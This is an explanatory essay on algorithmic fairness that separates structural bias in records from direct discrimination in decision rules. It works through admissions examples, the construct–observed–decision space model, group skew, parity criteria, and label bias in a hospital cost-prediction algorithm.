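# Structural bias in measurement and direct discrimination in decision rules: how to tell where unequal treatment of groups arises

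## Where can unequal treatment of groups arise?

Structural bias and direct discrimination can each make a decision process turn out worse for one group than for another. Structural bias is a distortion in the information about people, as when a test score, an arrest register or a medical bill misrepresents one group more than another. Direct discrimination happens at the point of decision, when two people from different groups have the same information on file but get different decisions. A gap can also arise without either, because the groups may really differ, on average, in the attribute that the decision is about.

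Computer scientists, designers of psychological tests, economists and lawyers have all had to distinguish structural bias in measurement from direct discrimination in decision rules, mostly using their own terms. What a college, a bank or a court should change depends on which one is causing the unequal treatment.

### From attribute to decision

A college admissions office, for example, would like to decide on academic potential. Nobody can see potential, so the office looks at a test score instead, then follows a procedure to make an offer or reject the applicant. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) describe decisions as a chain of this kind in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. One attribute they consider for admissions is grit, which researchers can measure only through questionnaires.

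The *construct* is the attribute a decision should depend on. The *record* is the observed data that stand in for it, such as a test score, and a *proxy* is any recorded quantity used in place of the construct. The *decision rule* is the procedure, human or automated, that turns a record into a decision. Examples include a committee's review of applicants' files and a line of code that admits everyone above a cutoff.

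When a college uses a statistical model, the *label* is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, such as first-year grades. In their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) regard distortion in the label as especially serious. Their examples are arrests as a measure of crime, sales as a measure of job performance and grades as a measure of academic success. A distorted input does not always do harm, because a model can sometimes learn from accurate outcomes to discount it. The model cannot correct a distorted label this way, and if it predicts the label well, it will reproduce the distortion.

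Every record contains some error, and most of it has nothing to do with groups. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use height to show how such error differs from error that varies by group. If someone measures a person many times with a sound ruler, the small mistakes go in both directions and the average approaches the true height. On dating websites, both men and women exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Taking those heights at face value would overstate the difference between the sexes, and collecting more data from the same websites would not correct the error.

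### One gap with three possible causes

Suppose academic potential follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and the college wants to admit everyone whose potential is above 1. Group A has a mean of 0, and the test measures its members exactly. The college therefore admits the 15.9% of group A who are more than one standard deviation above the mean.

It admits only 6.7% of group B. That could come about in any of these ways:

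- Under-recording: potential has the same distribution in B as in A, but the test puts every member of B 0.5 too low. A member of B needs a potential of 1.5 to score 1.
- Higher cutoff: potential has the same distribution and the test is accurate for everyone, but the college asks members of B for a score of 1.5.
- Lower mean: the test is accurate and the cutoff is 1 for everyone, but the mean potential in B is −0.5.

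The arithmetic is the same in each case. The college admits the 6.7% of group B who are more than 1.5 standard deviations above their group's mean. With 10,000 applicants from each group, it makes 1,587 offers to A and 668 to B.

An observer who knows only these rates cannot tell which explanation is correct. The scores would reveal a higher cutoff, because the scores in B would then have a mean of 0, like those in A, and the college would have rejected members of B with scores of 1.2 or 1.4. But under-recording and a lower mean produce the same scores and the same decisions. In both cases, the scores in B follow a normal distribution with a mean of −0.5, and the college admits everyone with a score above 1. An auditor therefore could not distinguish between these two explanations even with all of the college's records.

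Barocas and colleagues describe the same problem with a hypothetical hiring model. It predicts performance reviews from college grades and interview scores and ignores group membership, but still selects fewer people from one group because that group's past reviews were lower. Managers may have rated the group's work lower than it deserved. An unwelcoming workplace may have kept people from working as well as they could, or the difference may have started in their schooling or earlier. The data fit each of these explanations and any mixture of them.

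### Two questions that separate the cases

Two comparisons separate the three cases. In the first, we hold the record fixed and check whether the decision would change if an applicant's group changed but their score did not. In the second, we hold the construct fixed and check whether the chance of admission would change if an applicant's group changed but their potential did not.

The college would admit an applicant with a potential of 1.2 from group A. In the under-recording case, the same applicant in group B scores 0.7 and is rejected. The rule rejects a score of 0.7 from either group, so the unequal treatment arises in the test. In the higher-cutoff case, the applicant from B scores 1.2, as they would in A, but the college rejects that score only when it comes from B. In the lower-mean case, the applicant from B scores 1.2 and is admitted. Group B has fewer such applicants, but they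 get the same scores and decisions as they would in A.

| Case | Share of B admitted | Same score, different group: does the decision change? | Same potential, different group: does the chance change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-recording | 6.7% | No | Yes |
| Higher cutoff | 6.7% | Yes | Yes |
| Lower mean | 6.7% | No | No |

Each row has a different pair of answers, so anyone who could answer both questions would know which case applies. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) bases its account on the same two comparisons. It defines direct discrimination as different treatment of people with the same record, and total discrimination as different treatment of equally qualified people, which includes the effect of any bias that entered the record earlier.

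### What parity criteria pick up

Much of the research on fair algorithms addresses neither question and instead compares rates between groups. *Demographic parity* requires equal rates of favourable decisions, which here means equal admission rates. Its other names include statistical parity, equal acceptance rate and benchmarking, as *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes. *Equal opportunity* requires that qualified people be admitted at the same rate in each group. *Equalised odds* requires this for both qualified and unqualified people.

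Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they saw two flaws in demographic parity. A college could satisfy demographic parity by choosing applicants carefully from one group and carelessly from the other, as long as it admitted the same percentage of each. And if the groups differ in the share of applicants who qualify, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, which would admit every qualified applicant and nobody else.

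Demographic parity fails in all three cases of the worked example, even the lower-mean case, where the college makes no mistakes, which supports the complaint about perfect predictors. Equal opportunity does better if "qualified" means a potential above 1. It fails with under-recording and with the higher cutoff, where the college admits every qualified member of A but only 42% of the qualified members of B. It holds with the lower mean, where the college admits all qualified members of both groups. The college admits nobody unqualified in any of the cases, so equalised odds gives the same results.

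But colleges don't record potential. If a college counts everyone with a *score* above 1 as qualified, the result for under-recording reverses. Every member of B with such a score gets in, so equal opportunity appears to hold. Because the data came from the record, the criterion now checks the decision rule, although it sounds as if it concerns the construct.

Accurate outcome data would not fully remove the difficulty, as Hardt and colleagues show with two constructed lending situations. In one, the most accurate score for predicting repayment combines an applicant's financial activity with the applicant's group, so that members of one group get two points more than members of the other for the same activity. In the other, the most accurate score is the applicant's wealth, which differs between the groups and itself determines the chance of repayment. Many people would call only the score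 that uses group membership discriminatory. But group, score and repayment have exactly the same joint distribution in both situations. Any test that uses only those three quantities, including all the parity criteria above, therefore gives the same result for both scores, and telling them apart requires knowing how each score was produced.

### Why it is harder to hold the construct fixed

A researcher can hold the record fixed by sending out two copies with different names at the top, or by running a program twice with one field changed. Nobody can do this with potential, because it is a construct. As Jacobs and Wallach put it, people have to infer a construct from things they can observe, and every such inference rests on assumptions about how the two connect.

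The usual workaround is to use a later outcome, such as college grades, as a proxy for the construct. In the under-recording case, a student from B who scored 1.2 has a potential of 1.7, while a student from A with the same score has a potential of 1.2, so the student from B should earn better grades. In the lower-mean case, the two should do equally well.

Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, compared the first-year grades of students with the same SAT or ACT scores who entered several of the most selective American colleges between 2017 and 2023. Students from less advantaged high schools earned about the same grades as others with the same scores, and students from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups earned slightly lower grades. If the tests under-recorded either group's preparation, that group would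 have earned higher grades than others with the same scores. The researchers accept that average scores differ between groups, but argue that unequal schools and neighbourhoods affect academic preparation itself, so the averages would differ even on a perfect test.

This evidence is reliable only if the grades are. If professors marked group B down by as much as the test did, students from B would seem to do no better than their scores predicted, and under-recording would again look like a lower mean. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), a study of systems that trace the outlines of objects in pictures, calls this the *biased ruler effect*. The researchers had clean outlines to check against, which is rare. In one test with reference outlines that were too large, the measured accuracy gap between groups was 8.28 points, when the true gap was 1.65. With outlines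 that were too small, the measured gap was smaller than the true one. A developer who works to close the measured gap may therefore widen the real one.

Outcomes are also missing for most applicants. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, had 13,092 applications to a master's programme in public policy but grades only for the 2,159 applicants who attended, about one in six. They estimated the missing grades from the application files, and they acknowledge that the estimates could be wrong if those who did not enrol differed in ways the files do not show. The missing grades matter because the applicants whom under-recording hurts most are the ones the college rejects. In the worked example, these are the 919 members of B with a potential between 1 and 1.5, who will never have grades at that college. *Long-term Fairness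 with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from the decision-maker from outcomes that never occur, such as repayment of a loan that the bank refused to make.

Locating unequal treatment also requires specifying which attribute to hold fixed, and at what time. Friedler and colleagues note that an admissions office might care about potential at the time of application or potential at birth. In the lower-mean case, applicants with equal potential at the time of application have the same chance of admission regardless of group, but if worse schooling produced the half-point difference, the chance does depend on group among people who had equal potential at birth.

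### Both sources at once

A biased record and a discriminatory rule can occur together. If the test scores members of B 0.5 too low and the college also requires them to score 1.5, only those with a potential above 2 get in, which is 2.3% of the group. Their effects can also cancel out. If the college knows about the faulty test and lowers the cutoff for B to 0.5, it admits 15.9% of each group, and exactly the people it wanted. Applicants with equal potential then have equal chances, although a member of B with a score of 0.7 gets in and a member of A with the same score does not. A biased record can also occur alongside a real difference between the groups and exaggerate it.

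Bohren and colleagues give an invented medical example in which biases at different stages only partly offset each other. A nurse records each patient's history, and a physician uses the file to decide whether to recommend cancer screening. When files are identical, the physician recommends screening slightly less often for white patients than for Black patients. But nurses tend to describe white patients' histories in more serious language, so among patients who told the nurse the same things, white patients are slightly more likely to get the recommendation. The gap is much larger among patients with the same actual cancer status, because Black patients less often know their family's medical history. A researcher who compared only identical files would report discrimination against white patients.

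## How are structural bias and direct discrimination defined formally?

Comparing bias in the recorded data with bias in the decision requires a way to measure both. Friedler and colleagues proposed one in 2016. They treat people as points with distances between them and measure how much each step from attribute to decision changes those distances.

### Three spaces

The *construct space* places people by the construct, and by assumption the distance between two people in it correctly measures how similar they are for the purpose at hand. The *observed space* places the same people by their records. The *decision space* contains the outcomes, with distances between them. For a college, the outcomes can be decisions to admit or reject, or predictions of each applicant's performance that the college later compares with a cutoff.

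An observation process maps each person from the construct space to the observed space, and a decision rule maps them from the observed space to the decision space. The observation process can add noise, combine several attributes, leave some out, or include quantities unrelated to the construct. In one of Friedler and colleagues' examples, a parole system uses a family history of crime as a proxy for a person's own propensity to offend.

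A 2021 revision of the model has four spaces: a construct space and an observed space for features, and the same two for decisions. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (Poe and El Mestari, 2023) summarises this revision and then criticises it. For a bank, frugality is a construct feature and the debt-to-credit ratio is its observed proxy. Creditworthiness is a construct decision and loan default is its observed counterpart. The revised model can therefore represent label bias, which here is a distortion between creditworthiness and recorded default. The definitions below use the original three spaces.

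### Measuring what a step does to distances

The simplest measure of a step is its *distortion*, the largest change it makes to the distance between any two people. If a test takes half a point from every member of group B, a member of A and a member of B with equal potential end up 0.5 apart. No pair's distance changes by more than that, so the distortion is 0.5.

Because distortion depends on the worst pair, it is a poor guide to what happens to whole groups. For groups, the model uses the *Wasserstein distance*. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, explain this distance by picturing each group's distribution as a mound of sand. It is the least work that will reshape one mound into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it travels:

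W(A, B) = min over ν of ∫ d(a, b) dν(a, b)

Here d is the distance between two people, and ν is a *coupling*, a plan that matches all of group A with all of group B. If both groups' scores follow the same bell curve except that B's is half a point lower, every score moves half a point, so the distance between the groups is 0.5.

This works only when both groups are in the same space. Scores and admission decisions come in different units, so to compare one space with another the model uses the *Gromov–Wasserstein distance*, which compares shapes. It matches points in the first space with points in the second so that pairs keep their distances as nearly as possible:

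GW(X, Y) = ½ · min over ν of ∬ |d(x, x′) − e(y, y′)| dν(x, y) dν(x′, y′)

The letters d and e stand for distance in the first and second space. The 2016 paper omits ν from this integral, which must be a slip, because the minimum is taken over ν. *Min Generalized Sliced Gromov Wasserstein* (2026) gives a common version that squares the differences. It also describes the calculation as NP-hard in general, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Friedler and colleagues had stated that a standard algorithm could do it in time proportional to n⁶ for n points.

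### Group skew

To find out whether a step affects groups differently, Friedler and colleagues shrink each group to a single point and use the Wasserstein distance between two groups as the distance between their points. They take the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between this small space before the step and the same space after it, and divide by the number of pairs of groups. The result is the *between-group distance*. They also compare the internal shape of each group before and after the step, and average the results to get the *within-group distance*. Then:

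group skew = between-group distance ÷ within-group distance

They divide in order to discount changes that affect everyone alike, much as statisticians compare variation between groups with variation inside them. The steps have different names:

- *Structural bias* is group skew above some threshold t between the construct space and the observed space.
- *Direct discrimination*, in their sense, is group skew above t between the observed space and the decision space.
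- *Non-discrimination* is group skew of at most t between the construct space and the decision space.

They leave the choice of t open. As an example of structural bias, they cite research that found that SAT verbal questions work differently for African-American test-takers.

When two groups are the same size, the between-group distance is a quarter of the change in the distance between the groups, because two people drawn at random come from different groups half the time and the formula halves the result again. In the under-recording case, the groups are 0 apart in potential and 0.5 apart in scores, so the between-group distance is 0.125.

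The test subtracts the same half point from every member of B, so distances within B, like those within A, don't change. This makes the within-group distance 0 and the ratio undefined. Friedler and colleagues foresaw this problem but thought it unlikely to arise. They shift every point at random within a small radius δ to keep the within-group distance above zero, but the skew then depends on δ. If the within-group distance is about δ, the skew is about 12.5 when δ is 0.01 and about 125 when δ is 0.001. Group skew therefore has no definite value for a fixed penalty on every member of one group, which is about the plainest form of structural bias.

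A harmless change can also make the bias look small. Suppose the test multiplies everyone's potential by 1.1, then still subtracts half a point from the scores of members of B. The within-group distance rises to 0.056 and the skew is 2.2, although B is still half a point behind.

Group skew has no sign because the formula uses absolute differences. A test that gives members of B half a point too much has the same skew as one that gives them half a point too little, so finding structural bias this way doesn't reveal which group it harms.

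### The three cases under these definitions

How well the definitions separate under-recording, a higher cutoff and a lower mean depends on what goes into the decision space. One option is each applicant's margin, the number of points by which their score clears or misses the cutoff for their group. Another is the bare decision, with admission and rejection 1 apart. These are the between-group distances:

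| Case | Construct to record | Record to margin | Construct to margin | Record to yes/no | Construct to yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-recording | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.023 |
| Higher cutoff | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Lower mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.102 | 0.102 |

With margins, the definitions classify under-recording as structural bias, the higher cutoff as direct discrimination, and the lower mean as neither, as one would hope.

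With yes/no decisions, they don't. The college admits 15.9% of A and 6.7% of B in all three cases, so the groups are 0.092 apart in the decision space. With under-recording or the lower mean, the groups are 0.5 apart in scores, so the distance falls by 0.408. This counts as a change even though the college applies one cutoff to everyone. With the higher cutoff for group B, the distance rises by only 0.092, from 0. The within-group distances are the same in all three cases, so dividing by them does not change how the cases rank. By this measure, direct discrimination is more than four times as large with under-recording or the lower mean as it is with the higher cutoff.

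The last column has a similar fault, because its highest figure belongs to the lower-mean case, where the college makes no mistakes. The order also depends on the arbitrary distance between admission and rejection. If that distance were 3 instead of 1, the higher cutoff would rank as the worst case of direct discrimination.

Comparing people with identical records avoids this difficulty. A rule with a single cutoff passes this test, and a rule with a higher cutoff for one group fails it, whatever the units. Datta and colleagues apply a test of this kind to online advertising, which they call discriminatory if changing only a person's protected group changes the ads that the person sees. Friedler and colleagues comment that such a test assumes the rest of the record is correct. The test therefore cannot find structural bias, but it can still correctly detect direct discrimination in the rule.

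Group skew can also miss discrimination that would be revealed by comparing applicants with identical records. Suppose the test is accurate and scores have the same distribution in both groups, but the college ranks A from best to worst and B from worst to best. All the distances within and between the groups are the same as they would be if the college ranked both from best to worst, so the skew is the same too. This happens because the Gromov–Wasserstein distance matches whichever points fit best, without tracking which individual each point represents.

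Both definitions classify a rule that corrects a biased test as direct discrimination. If the college gives members of B their half point back, the gap between the groups falls from 0.5 to 0. The between-group distance for this step is 0.125, the same as for the bias it removes, so the correction is direct discrimination in Friedler and colleagues' sense. It also fails the comparison of identical records, even though it gives applicants with equal potential equal chances. A finding of direct discrimination under either definition therefore does not show whether the whole process treats equally able people unequally.

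### Two assumptions about the construct

The construct space is out of sight, so nobody can calculate structural bias or non-discrimination from the record alone. Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions that people use to fill the gap:

- *What you see is what you get*: the distortion between the construct space and the observed space is at most some small number, such as 0.01. The record is therefore nearly right about everyone.
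- *We're all equal*: in the construct space, the Wasserstein distance between any two groups is close to zero. Individuals differ, but the groups have nearly the same distribution.

"What you see is what you get" is about how the construct relates to the record, while "we're all equal" is about the construct alone. Some people adopt "we're all equal" on moral grounds, because they want decisions to treat the groups as equal whether or not they are. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a variant in which groups have equal potential but may differ in the talents they have developed.

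Two groups can differ in the construct even when there is structural bias. Their true averages might differ by 0.2 while their average test scores differ by 0.5, so that the bias exaggerates a real difference. Friedler and colleagues also make this point, but add that in practice people who suspect structural bias often assume the groups are equal, because they know so little about the construct.

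The 2016 "we're all equal" assumption does not refer to the observation process. If groups were equal and the record were perfectly accurate, the record would show no gap and both assumptions would be true. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) adds a claim about observation, presenting "we're all equal" as the belief that any differences between groups come from a biased or mistaken observation process.

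The two contradict each other once the record shows a gap, as *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) notes. Both can still be false, as in the example with a real difference of 0.2. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, mentions the further possibility that a group with worse recorded results is actually better qualified than the rest of the population.

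### What a decision rule can guarantee

Friedler and colleagues define *fairness* separately from non-discrimination. They call a process fair if people who are close in the construct space always get decisions that are close in the decision space. They consider two kinds of decision rule. An *individual fairness mechanism* keeps the distance between two people's decisions nearly the same as the distance between their records. A *group fairness mechanism* gives all groups nearly the same distribution of decisions, as demographic parity does. To exclude trivial rules such as rejecting everyone, they require that each possible decision go to somebody.

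The first theorem is that an individual fairness mechanism produces fair decisions if what you see is what you get. The proof adds the errors from the record and the decision rule. For example, if each changes distances by at most 0.01, two applicants whose potential differs by 0.05 will get decisions at most 0.07 apart.

That result depends on a decision space with fine gradations. The second theorem rules out fairness when the only outcomes are separate ones such as yes and no, even with an accurate record. A college that admits some applicants and rejects others has to draw a line somewhere, and two almost identical applicants on either side of it get opposite decisions. An earlier definition by Dwork and colleagues, on which this one is modelled, compares people's probabilities of each outcome. A college could satisfy that earlier definition with a lottery in which the chance of admission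 rises smoothly with the score.

By the third theorem, if we're all equal, a group fairness mechanism is non-discriminatory no matter how bad the record is. The groups are close together in both the construct space and the decision space, so the distance between them cannot have changed much. The skew is at most the larger of the two tolerances divided by the smoothing radius δ. With both tolerances at 0.01, the limit is 1 if δ is 0.01, but 10 if δ is 0.001. The guarantee covers only group totals, so the college that ranks group B from worst to best would meet it.

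Each mechanism fails under the wrong assumption. If the record is accurate and the groups differ, a group fairness mechanism has to give different decisions to people of equal ability in order to bring the groups into line. Friedler and colleagues also construct a counterexample for structural bias, in which two groups really differ and the record exaggerates the difference. Suppose again that the real gap is 0.2 and the recorded gap is 0.5:

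- A group fairness mechanism reduces the gap in decisions to 0. The group that really does better loses its advantage of 0.2.
- An individual fairness mechanism keeps the gap at 0.5. The other group suffers for a difference of 0.3 that does not exist.

Friedler and colleagues conclude that the choice of mechanism must follow from an explicit choice of assumption. But in this example both assumptions are false and both mechanisms discriminate. Assuming that the recorded gap is real is closer to the truth if more than half of it is real, and assuming that the groups are equal is closer if less than half is.

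Binns also disputes the view that individual fairness goes with trusting the record and group fairness with distrusting it. An admissions panel might believe that disadvantage costs one group an average of 100 points on the SAT. It can still apply individual fairness, which treats similar individuals similarly, by counting an applicant from that group with a 1500 as similar to an applicant from outside it with a 1600. Conversely, a panel that trusts the scores can use a group measure such as equal calibration, which requires predicted chances of success to be equally accurate for each group but allows the groups' actual success rates to differ.

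In the 2016 model's terms, the panel that adds 100 points changes the distances in the observed space because it thinks the new distances are closer to the construct. An individual fairness mechanism may then work well. The theorems still hold, but the disagreement is now about the distances the panel feeds into the mechanism rather than the type of mechanism.

### Parity tests and amplified disparities

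Yeom and Tschantz keep the three spaces but find the definition based on the Gromov–Wasserstein distance hard to compute and reason about, so they compare rates instead. They also drop the tolerances from both assumptions. In their version, "we're all equal" means the construct is statistically independent of group membership, and "what you see is what you get" means the recorded value equals the construct for every person.

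Their criterion for discrimination is *disparity amplification*, which occurs when the gap between groups is larger in a model's predictions than in the construct. For a yes/no prediction, the gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' rates of "yes". With more categories, it is half the sum of the absolute differences in each category's rate, called the total variation distance.

This criterion works better than group skew for yes/no decisions because it measures both gaps in percentage points. Suppose the construct is whether an applicant is qualified, meaning that their potential is above 1. The gap in admissions is 9.2 points in all three cases. With under-recording or a higher cutoff, the groups contain equal shares of qualified people, so the gap grows from 0 to 9.2 points. With the lower mean, the gap in qualified people is already 9.2 points, so the admissions decision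 doesn't widen it. However, the criterion does not distinguish a faulty test from a higher cutoff, because it compares only the construct with the decision and leaves out the record.

The construct cannot usually be measured directly, so Yeom and Tschantz use the criterion to choose between tests that require only recorded data. A test suits an assumption if, under that assumption, every model that passes the test avoids amplification and every perfect model passes.

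Demographic parity suits the assumption that "we're all equal". It prevents amplification even if the assumption is false, because it allows no gap in predictions between the groups, but it lowers accuracy when the groups differ. A model's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, can then be at most 1 minus half the real gap, or 95.4% in the lower-mean case.

Equalised odds suits the "what you see is what you get" assumption that the record is accurate. When the record is wrong, a model can satisfy equalised odds and still amplify a disparity. In the under-recording case, the college satisfies equalised odds as measured by scores but creates the whole 9.2-point gap.

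Unlike Yeom and Tschantz, Binns associates equal false positive rates, one part of equalised odds, with a belief in structural bias. Yeom and Tschantz have the better argument when the label is wrong. A false positive is an error relative to the recorded outcome, so equalising false positive rates does not correct errors in that outcome.

They also examined *predictive parity*, which requires that people with the same prediction be qualified at the same rate in each group. It puts no effective limit on disparity under either assumption. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another are qualified. A model could select 99% of the first group and 1% of the second and still satisfy predictive parity if, in each group, 60.2% of the people it selected and 39.8% of those it rejected were qualified.

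Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either assumption holds exactly in practice, so they add intermediate ones. A number α between 0 and 1 stands for the share of the recorded gap that is real, and a model passes if its gap is no more than α times the recorded one. If the recorded gap is 9.2 points and half of it is real, the model may have a gap of up to 4.6 points. Setting α to 0 gives demographic parity, while setting it to 1 gives a weaker test than equalised odds, since it limits only the size of the gap. If α is too low, the model loses accuracy, and if it is too high, the model may amplify a disparity. The right value cannot be determined from the record, and they would leave the choice to "social research and public dialogue".

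These definitions concern only the size of gaps between groups. Yeom and Tschantz give the example of a model that is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. If half of each group is qualified, the model selects half of each group and so doesn't amplify any gap. They therefore treat failing their criterion as evidence against a model, but don't take passing it as proof that the model is fair.

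They offer a stronger version for numerical constructs such as potential. It allows a gap in decisions only in proportion to the gap in the construct and to how sharply decisions respond to the construct. A cutoff makes that response infinitely sharp, so this version permits any gap in decisions until the researcher rescales the construct.

### The objection that nobody can know the construct

Poe and El Mestari reject the model of construct and observed spaces, which they call highly influential. They object more generally that researchers on fair algorithms tend to treat every difference in outcomes as an inaccuracy. If groups differ in the population, an accurate model will give them different outcomes, and making those outcomes more alike will make the model less accurate. They regard this trade-off as a fact about the data that changing the definitions cannot remove.

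They make a more specific case against the 2016 and 2021 versions of the model. Structural bias and non-discrimination both involve an unobservable space, so conclusions about them depend on accepting that the space exists and making assumptions about its contents. The model also rests on the assumption that institutions want to satisfy abstract standards, but a bank may care about loan default itself and not about any underlying creditworthiness. And if a record represents a construct badly, they argue, the answer is to choose better observations, which is different from equalising outcomes.

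If the bank's decision should depend only on default, then default is the construct, and an accurate register of defaults contains no label bias. But many institutions have no accurate record of what their decisions should depend on. In Yeom and Tschantz's example of sentencing, a court presumably wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, even if the police never catch them. Recorded reoffending is only a proxy for this, and it is biased if the police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct.

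Poe and El Mestari are less convincing on direct discrimination. They argue that skew between the record and the decision can arise only when a model's outcomes fail to represent its sample, which would make it an ordinary inaccuracy that ordinary methods can address. But suppose a college has always required a higher score from group B and trains a model on its past decisions, with group membership among the inputs. An accurate model will learn the higher cutoff, so it will represent the sample faithfully and still treat people with the same score differently.

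Poe and El Mestari support the trade-off with an experiment in which they applied several standard methods for removing disparities to three artificial data sets. In the first data set, the strongest repair cut their figure for group skew from 2,356 to 2.3. This figure is the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them in a single data set, so it differs from the 2016 measure, which compares two spaces. The result shows that such repairs change the data drastically, but it shows a loss of accuracy only if the original data represented the population. They state this as an assumption, and someone who suspects structural bias would question it.

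Other researchers have disputed the trade-off on those grounds. *How to be fair?* (2024) calls it false because researchers usually measure both fairness and accuracy on data that they assume to be biased. *ABCFair* (2024), a comparison of methods for making models fairer, tested this on school-performance data with both biased and unbiased labels. The researchers trained all the models on the biased labels. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on biased labels, as the trade-off implies, but more accurate when tested on the unbiased ones. The methods that had seemed to offer the best balance also did worse on the unbiased labels. This evidence comes from only one data set, but it is also relevant to the complaint about unknowable constructs, since a better measurement was available for comparison.

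Poe and El Mestari had allowed for such results, accepting that equalising outcomes can raise accuracy when a sample is unrepresentative. They attribute the gain to coincidence and note that it must stop once the outcomes are as similar as the groups really are. They and the defenders of the model can agree on this arithmetic. In the example with a real gap of 0.2 and a recorded gap of 0.5, narrowing the gap in decisions improves accuracy until the gap reaches 0.2 and reduces accuracy after that.

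## How do records come to misrepresent one group more than another, and what reveals it?

Whether a recorded gap is real or exaggerated depends on how the record was made. Social scientists study this through *measurement modelling*, which means stating the assumptions that link a construct to its record. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people who build decision systems should do the same, and they trace many unfair results to untested assumptions of this kind.

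### The assumptions behind a measurement

Using income to measure socioeconomic status assumes that status depends on income alone and that the recorded income is correct. An artist with a large fortune and a low income has a higher status than the measure implies. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system mismeasured income by adding up the wages that reached a claimant's account in a rolling one-month period. Someone who received a monthly wage of £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April therefore appeared to earn £2,000 a month, and lost benefits.

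Jacobs and Wallach recommend checking such assumptions for reliability and validity. *Reliability* means that a measurement stays the same as long as the construct does. A model that rated New York teachers by their students' test scores gave one experienced teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. But a reliable measurement can still be structurally biased. For example, a test may score every member of group B half a point too low every time.

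*Validity* means that a measurement captures the right thing. It is a matter of degree, and the evidence for it takes several forms, including these:

- Content validity: the measurement covers everything relevant to the construct and nothing else.
- Convergent validity: it agrees with established measures of the same construct.
- Discriminant validity: it does not follow some other attribute more closely than the construct itself does.
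- Predictive validity: it goes together with other things that ought to accompany the construct.

A measurement can do well on these checks across a whole population and still fail when a researcher compares groups. If members of two groups have the same score but differ in other things that should correlate with the construct, the score probably means something different in each group.

### Where the distortion enters

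Causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, help to show where a record goes wrong. Distortion can enter through the features, which are the recorded facts that a model uses to make predictions. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, give the example of measuring job stability by the number of days someone worked in the past three years. Women who took maternity leave have fewer days on file than equally stable colleagues:

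job stability → days worked on file ← maternity leave ← sex

Individual test questions can be biased in a similar way if they are harder for one group than for equally able members of another. A model trained on accurate labels may learn to adjust for the missing days, but only if its inputs indicate which applicants are women.

Distortion can also enter through the label. In another of Adriaensen and colleagues' examples, a lender turns down 10% of the people in a poor neighbourhood who could repay a loan, because of where they live. If the label is the past decision, it depends on both ability to repay and neighbourhood:

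ability to repay → recorded decision ← neighbourhood

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, describes how an admissions algorithm at St George's Medical School, trained on past decisions, learned to screen out women and racial minorities. A label can also be too broad. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims, but its label covered any inaccurate claim, including those with honest mistakes. Investigators later found that the algorithm's errors varied with claimants' age and disability.

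In other cases the recorded outcomes are correct, but only some people have one. This is the problem of *selective labels*. Courts, for example, learn about re-arrest only for defendants they release. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, describe how the decision controls what the record can contain:

information about the person, on file or not → decision → outcome recorded or missing

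Missing outcomes distort records most when the decision-maker used information that was never recorded, because the people whose outcomes are known then differ from the rest in ways a model cannot detect. A decision can also change the outcome. Enrolling patients in a treatment programme may improve their health, and Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Fragility of Fairness* that the interest rate a bank sets affects whether a borrower repays. A bank that charges one group more could therefore create a difference in default rates that later seems to justify the higher charge.

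Finally, a group may be under-represented. Each person's record can be correct, but the data contain too few members of the group:

group → chance of being in the data

The usual worry is that a model trained on such data will fit the majority well and everyone else badly.

### Medical cost as a proxy for medical need

The best-documented case of label bias comes from American hospitals. Many of them run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help from nurses and more appointments, and use commercial software to find candidates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. Unusually for outside researchers, they could see the software's inputs, its predictions, the label it was trained on and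 what later happened to the patients.

The software did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The scores predicted cost almost equally well for both races. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked the software only against its own label, cost, would have found little wrong with it.

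The bias appeared when the researchers compared the same scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. These laboratory results and vital signs are valuable because the count of conditions depends on recorded diagnoses. If Black patients see doctors less often, some of their illnesses may be undiagnosed, and the count would understate the gap.

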